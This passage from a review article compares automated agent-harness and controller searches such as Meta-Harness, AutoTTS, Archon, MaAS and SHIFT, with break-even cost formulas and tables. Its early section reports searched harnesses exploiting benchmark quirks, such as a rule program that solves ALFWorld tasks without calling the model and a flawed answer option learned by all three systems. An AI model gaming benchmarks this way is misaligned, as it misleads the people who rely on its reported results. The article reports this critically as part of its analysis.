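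In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of the gains from three rewriting systems. To measure the effect of extra computation, they gave the original harness as much computation as the rewritten one used. To measure overfitting, they removed shortcuts that work only because of how the benchmark is built. An AI agent proposed which parts to remove, and a person checked its choices. Across the 21 search-task settings with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The rest is an upper limit on real improvement.

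On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Meta-Harness's shortcut was a 503-line program of fixed rules that solved every search task without calling the model. In a set of multiple-choice maths questions, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and all three systems learned to choose it. The held-out questions had the same flaw. One rewritten harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option but only 22 of the 71 that didn't, so a gain on held-out tasks can still come from a quirk of the benchmark.

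Extra computation mattered most on a creativity test that rewards larger sets of good answers. In three settings of that test, giving the original harness the same amount of computation recovered between half and all of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues attributed most of Meta-Harness's gains to neither cause. But two of the four rewritten harnesses scored below the original on held-out bugs, so not all of the unexplained gain is real improvement.

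*HarnessTTT* (2026) provides some evidence that a rewritten harness can help models other than the one it was developed with. The harness was developed with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and then used with five other models. Each model ran the same 48-step search from the original harness and from the rewritten one. Average scores over eleven tasks were 1.2 to 13.4 points higher with the rewritten harness, and the model that used the new tools most gained the most. However, each model ran only one search from each harness, and searches with the same number of steps can use different numbers of tokens.

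None of the three criticised teams appears to have replied directly to Wang and colleagues. The closest to a reply is a September 2026 paper co-written by Yoonho Lee, lead author of *Meta-Harness*. Ding and colleagues say its method constrains how new harnesses are proposed and selected, to reduce overfitting and improve transfer.

Other recent work uses more demanding tests. Xu tests on held-out tasks and on five benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of the search. *HarnessCompass* uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and 450 for testing. At a success rate of 75%, one attempt at each of 450 tasks gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with over 7 for 34 tasks. *Evo-Bench* (2026) limits every search to 20 iterations and 48 hours, and compares the results with the starting harness and with human-built harnesses. Neither baseline gives the original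 agent extra attempts.

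## Can a searched design repay its cost or lower it?

A searched design can repay its cost if it is cheap to run and the buyer has enough questions for it. The best argument for search is that the buyer pays for a design once, while voting and retries add a cost to every question. But the early searches mostly produced agents that also cost more per question, which often never become the cheaper way to get a right answer. Searches that penalize candidates for using more computation have done better.

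### The break-even point

Suppose a search costs *C* dollars. The designed agent then costs $c_d$ per question and answers a share $a_d$ correctly, while a hand-made agent costs $c_h$ and answers a share $a_h$ correctly. After *n* questions, the designed agent has cost $C + n\,c_d$ in total and produced $n\,a_d$ right answers. It is cheaper per right answer when

$$\frac{C+n\,c_d}{n\,a_d}<\frac{c_h}{a_h}$$

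Solving for *n* gives the break-even point:

$$n=\frac{C}{\dfrac{a_d\,c_h}{a_h}-c_d}$$

The designed agent can recover its design cost only if the denominator is positive, which requires accuracy to rise by a larger proportion than running cost. An agent that scores 66% instead of 60% gets 10% more answers right, so it must cost less than 10% more to run.

In this example with invented prices, a search costs $400 and one model call costs one cent. The search might find either better instructions for a single call, which score 66%, or a two-call agent that checks its own draft and scores 72%. The table shows how many questions each must answer to break even against two hand-made agents.

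| Designed agent | Against one call (60%, $0.01) | Against a vote of five (66%, $0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions (66%, $0.01) | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| Draft and check (72%, $0.02) | Never | About 11,600 |

Whether a searched design repays its cost depends more on the alternative it is compared with than on which design is chosen. Search looks best when it replaces an expensive vote, and a company that already pays for five calls per question could recover the $400 search cost fairly soon. When the saving per question is small, a slight rise in the price of a call can greatly delay break-even. If the better instructions are longer and raise that price by 5%, breaking even takes 800,000 questions instead of 400,000.

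Cost per right answer is the natural measure when the user can recognise a right answer and pay for another try if the first one fails. With independent tries, the average cost of success is then *c*/*a*. Many users can't check answers like this, and for them a wrong answer may be expensive. If each right answer is worth *v* dollars, the designed agent repays its cost after

$$n=\frac{C}{v\,(a_d-a_h)-(c_d-c_h)}$$

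If each right answer is worth $1, the draft-and-check agent breaks even against a single call after about 3,600 questions, but it never breaks even by the first measure.

### Early searches rarely repaid their cost

El and colleagues applied the first measure to Meta Agent Search. They ran the search three times on each of four benchmarks, with 30 iterations per run, using the same models as Hu and colleagues and starting from seven hand-made agents. The table gives scores on held-out questions for the agent with the best training score, averaged over the three runs.

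| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Search shown all earlier designs | Search shown only the starting agents | Search shown the seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large, so the search did find more accurate agents. But on average, the search did worse when the meta-agent could read all its earlier designs than when it could read none. Most of that gap comes from MGSM, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the effect is less general than the average suggests. Still, showing every earlier design is the standard method, and there is no sign here that it helps.

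Showing the model the archive of earlier designs also costs more, because the archive grows with each iteration and steadily raises the price of writing the next design. The resulting designs were also the most expensive of the three groups to run. Designs written without reference to earlier ones were the cheapest, but on average even they cost more per question than the starting agents.

The designed agents broke even in only two cases, on DROP and MMLU when the meta-agent saw only the starting agents, and each case took about 15,000 questions to break even. In every other case, they cost more per right answer at any scale.

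The formula makes this a strict test. On MGSM, either of the two better search methods raised accuracy by more than a third in relative terms. To never break even, the resulting agents must have cost at least 35% to 39% more per question than the best starting agent. A buyer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might gladly pay that much more for 13 to 15 extra right answers per hundred questions. El and colleagues say their analysis best suits tasks with a reliable check.

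A company also pays for all thirty designs in a search but normally uses one. It could get more from the others by sending each question to the most suitable design, but only if different designs were good at different questions. The designs tended to succeed on the same questions, especially when the meta-agent saw the seven best so far. At least one of the 90 designs from three runs was right on 94% to 96% of the training questions, but this is weak evidence that the designs have different strengths, because 90 guesses at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right option.

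These agents ran on GPT-3.5, and models are far cheaper now. Lower prices alone wouldn't change the break-even point, since halving every price halves both *C* and the saving per question. A cheaper search would lower it. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports that ten generations of a self-improving coding agent, plus the initial set-up, cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.03 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, though that includes benchmark tests, which the *SelfSearch* figures leave out. When a design costs only a few dollars, whether it repays that cost depends almost entirely on whether the finished agent is cheap enough to run.

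### A search that learns when to stop

AutoTTS is the search by Zheng and colleagues that found a cheaper rule than a 64-sample vote. The rule, called a controller, manages several separate lines of reasoning, or branches, on the same question. At each step it can do one of five things:

- start a new branch and let the model write its first 500 tokens
- let an existing branch continue for another 500 tokens
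- check what answer a branch would give if it stopped now
- abandon a branch
- stop and give a final answer

One possible controller is a vote of 64, which starts 64 branches, lets them all finish and counts the answers. A good controller should reach the same answer sooner on easy questions and reserve compute for hard ones.

Testing every controller with live model calls would take a great deal of compute, so the team generated all the reasoning in advance. For each problem and each of four small Qwen3 models, they stored 128 complete reasoning traces, along with the answer that each trace would have given at every 500-token point. When a candidate controller "continues" a branch, the test program reads out the next stored piece. Those tokens still count against the controller's score, but no model has to generate them again.

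The paper's stored traces for the 30 search problems total roughly 230 million tokens. The team tested each controller 64 times, and 64 fresh runs of the final one on these problems would have taken about 3.7 billion tokens. But replaying traces works only because a controller never changes what the model writes. A search that tries new prompts, tools or critiques needs new text for every candidate, so it can't reuse old traces.

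A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the controllers over five rounds, with access to each earlier controller's accuracy, token use and step-by-step decisions. The formal objective penalized token use, but the team chose the final controller by accuracy alone. The pressure to save tokens therefore came from the instructions and feedback given to the agent.

The winning controller keeps a running average of how strongly the finished branches agree. It stops when that average is high and not falling, so one chance cluster of matching answers isn't enough to stop it. If agreement stalls, it starts more branches. It also gives extra tokens to branches that agree with the leading answer, which saves time when that answer is right but could reinforce a mistake that many branches share.

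Earlier voting methods are a fair comparison here because every method used the same models and questions. The adaptive vote in the table below is hand-designed. It collects answers one at a time and stops once the leading answer is very likely to win. The figures are averages over the four models and two held-out maths contests.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 64 | 45.2% | 1,083,000 |
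| Adaptive vote, up to 64 answers | 45.2% | 507,000 |
| AutoTTS, cheaper setting | 45.3% | 331,000 |
| AutoTTS, more expensive setting | 47.1% | 622,000 |

The often-quoted saving of about 70% is relative to the fixed vote of 64. Relative to the adaptive vote, the saving is about 35%, and there was none on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was equal only on average. The lower-compute setting scored 4.3 points above the adaptive vote on Qwen3-1.7B but slightly below it on the other three models. The higher-compute setting gained about two points over both votes, again mostly because of Qwen3-1.7B.

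The controller also saved tokens on a model from another family. With a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, its lower-token setting scored 26.3% on one maths contest using 279,000 tokens per question, while the vote over 64 answers scored 26.7% using 986,000. With Qwen3-1.7B on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the controller scored 41.6% using 151,000 tokens, while the adaptive vote scored 41.0% using 186,000.

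The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.9, which apparently doesn't include generating the stored traces. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, the traces would add about $23. The controller's savings would then cover both costs after about 840 questions compared with the vote of 64, or about 3,600 compared with the adaptive vote. This is a much better result than El and colleagues found for Meta Agent Search, mainly because the finished controller is cheaper to run than the alternatives. A user who needs only one call per question wouldn't get these savings.

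Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pareto to Preference*, extended the method to users with their own limits on accuracy, cost and waiting time. A fresh search for one user cost $10.30 on one set of contest problems and $12.34 on another. Reusing controllers and advice from 100 earlier searches lowered the cost to $7.40 and $8.84. If each earlier search cost as much as a fresh one, the savings would cover the cost of all 100 after about 350 more users.

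Besides saving money, reuse produced controllers that met all of a user's limits more often on held-out problems (83.9% of the time instead of 79.2% on the first set). An unmodified AutoTTS controller did so at best 35.5% of the time on those problems. It had been designed without knowledge of the limits, so this is weak evidence against AutoTTS but fairly good evidence that a cheap design for one user may be useless to another.

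### Same model, same budget?

Three other searches limit or penalize computation. *Archon* (Saad-Falcon, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2024) combines several models under a cap on calls and tokens. MaAS, from *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), assembles a different agent for each question and penalizes token use. SHIFT, from *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026), also builds an agent for each question, but it penalizes waiting time and the number of agents and tools as well as token use.

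| Search | Same model as its rivals? | Same budget as its rivals? | Repeated attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTTS | Yes | No, but it reports scores at many budgets | Fixed and adaptive votes of up to 64 |
| Archon | No | Yes, in one set of tests | Repeated samples from the best single model |
| MaAS | Yes | No, but it reports costs | Vote of five |
| SHIFT | Yes | No, but it reports tokens | A vote without tools |

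Archon chooses how many models write answers, how many answers each writes, and which further calls criticise, rank, check or merge them. These choices allow 9,576 combinations. The search first excludes any combination over the buyer's limit. It then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick the next combination to test. It needed about 90% fewer tests than random search to find a good one.

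With equal budgets, Archon's designs scored 12.4% higher than rival systems, which included agents from Meta Agent Search and AFlow. But each rival used a single model, while Archon could use ten. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that merging answers from eight models generally beat repeated samples from the best one at the same budget. Some of Archon's lead therefore probably comes from access to more models, and the comparison can't show how much comes from better search.

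A design that serves many tasks can break even more easily because it spreads its cost over more questions. The Archon team searched for a single general-purpose design and tested it on three benchmarks not used in the search. It kept at least 91% of the score of designs made for each benchmark. Agents from Meta Agent Search and AFlow kept only about two-thirds to three-quarters.

In the MaAS comparison, every method ran on GPT-4o-mini. On a set of maths problems, MaAS's search cost $3.38, and the finished system scored 51.8% and cost $0.42 to run on the whole test. AFlow's search cost $22.50, and its agent scored 51.3% and cost $1.66 to run. A hand-made debate needed no search but cost $6.76 to run and scored 48.5%. By the break-even formula, savings over the debate would cover MaAS's search cost halfway through the test and AFlow's after about four passes through it.

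A debate is easy to beat on cost, though. A single call scored 46.3%, so MaAS would have to cost less than 12% more than a single call to break even. That seems unlikely, since MaAS usually combines several calls. The published cost comparison omits both the single call and the vote of five, which scored 47.9%.

SHIFT is the most recent test, and all its agents run on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A small local model predicts which agent will suit each question, and the system runs only that agent. Token counts below are multiples of those for a single direct call, averaged over six benchmarks.

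| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools, not optimised (DSPy) | 61.1% | 2.3× |
| The same with searched instructions (GEPA) | 66.5% | 2.5× |
| One agent with tools (ReAct) | 66.4% | 12.3× |
| Best rival search (Trace) | 72.7% | 40.8× |
| SHIFT, cheaper mode | 74.5% | 27.7× |
| SHIFT, full search | 79.9% | 84.3× |

The lower-compute mode beat the best rival search by a small margin, 1.8 points, while using 32% fewer tokens, but it was 7 points behind on spreadsheets. The full search did far better on the hardest tasks, scoring 59.3% on questions about long office documents, compared with 29.3% for the best rival. On school maths, short programs and questions that link several articles, it gained at most a few points over a single call.

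A vote without tools is a poor control for the harder tasks, because a model that can't open a file will fail however often it tries. A fairer control would run the ReAct agent several times and then vote or pick the best result. The full search used about as many tokens as seven runs of the ReAct agent, and the lower-token mode about as many as two. Sagar and colleagues also leave out of their comparison the compute used to train the small model, and they trained a separate one for each benchmark, so these figures aren't enough to calculate the break-even point.

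The searched instructions deserve more attention than they get. They raised accuracy by 5.4 points, or about 9% in relative terms, while using about 9% more tokens. That is the kind of gain a design change should produce, and it may be well worth having, but the instructions still fail the first break-even test because the number of tokens per correct answer hardly changed.

### How a price changes the search

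When an agent's score includes a penalty for model calls, removing a useless call raises the score. The best evidence comes from running the same system with and without such a penalty. In MaAS, removing the token penalty raised the cost per question by 49% on maths and 37% on short programs, while accuracy changed by less than one point.

SHIFT's results support the same conclusion. The small model was trained to propose useful additions to an agent. Accepting its top-ranked proposal at each step gave 79.8% accuracy with 120 times the tokens of a single call. Looking several steps ahead, using predictions that take compute into account, gave 79.9% with 84 times the tokens. On the office documents, token use fell by 46%, although the agents used their tools about as often as before.

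Across 28,568 puzzle-solving workflows in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), those with a memory shared between agents had an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the rest, but cost about twice as much. Workflows with a central coordinator cost about 70% more than the others and scored no better. The workflows differed in other ways too, so these averages don't isolate the effect of each part. A search that penalized cost would keep a coordinator only if it raised the score enough to justify the extra cost.

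A cap on computation doesn't have this effect, because any agent below the cap can use the rest of its allowance without penalty. Archon's designs averaged 32 to 44 calls per question. Methods also don't always stay within a cap. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) describes a search with a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, which a rival method, TextGrad, tended to overuse.

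The price should depend on what a right answer is worth. If a right answer is worth *v* dollars, an agent's value per question is $v\,a - c$, which ranks agents the same way as $a - c/v$. At one cent per call, the vote of five in the earlier two-answer example with *p* = 0.6 is worth keeping over a single call only if a right answer is worth more than about 48 cents. A search should therefore treat the same vote differently when designing an agent for a medical service than for a trivia game.

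Too much pressure to save computation leads to a different failure. AutoTTS's first controller cut so many tokens that accuracy fell, and the designing agent had to restore some of the budget in later rounds. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues let the agent set many thresholds separately instead of deriving them all from one setting. The resulting controller used 84% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. Its thresholds suited the problems used in the search but made it stop too early on new ones.

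A search that judges one change at a time can also miss additions that help only in combination. When SHIFT always made the single change with the best predicted value, it used only 5.3 times the tokens of a direct call but scored 60.2%. A second agent may seem wasteful until it gets the right tool, so this kind of search will tend to reject it.

Including cost as a goal can also help a search find better designs for the same effort. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) describes an agent that searches for accurate, low-cost designs for systems that look up documents before answering. Across ten runs of 30 trials each, its typical best score was 77% at $0.00074 per question. The strongest rival, a standard statistical optimiser that also took cost into account, reached 71.5% at $0.00128. Because both methods had the same goals, the advantage comes from how the agent searched and not from the inclusion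 of cost alone. The system generated its own test questions, so the scores may not carry over to questions from real users.

Some savings come after the search. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) starts its search from a single call and tests each new workflow on performance and cost. It then replaces the separate agents in the winning workflow with one agent that carries out the whole workflow. This is a useful test for any searched team, because a buyer who can get the same answers from one agent has no reason to pay for several.
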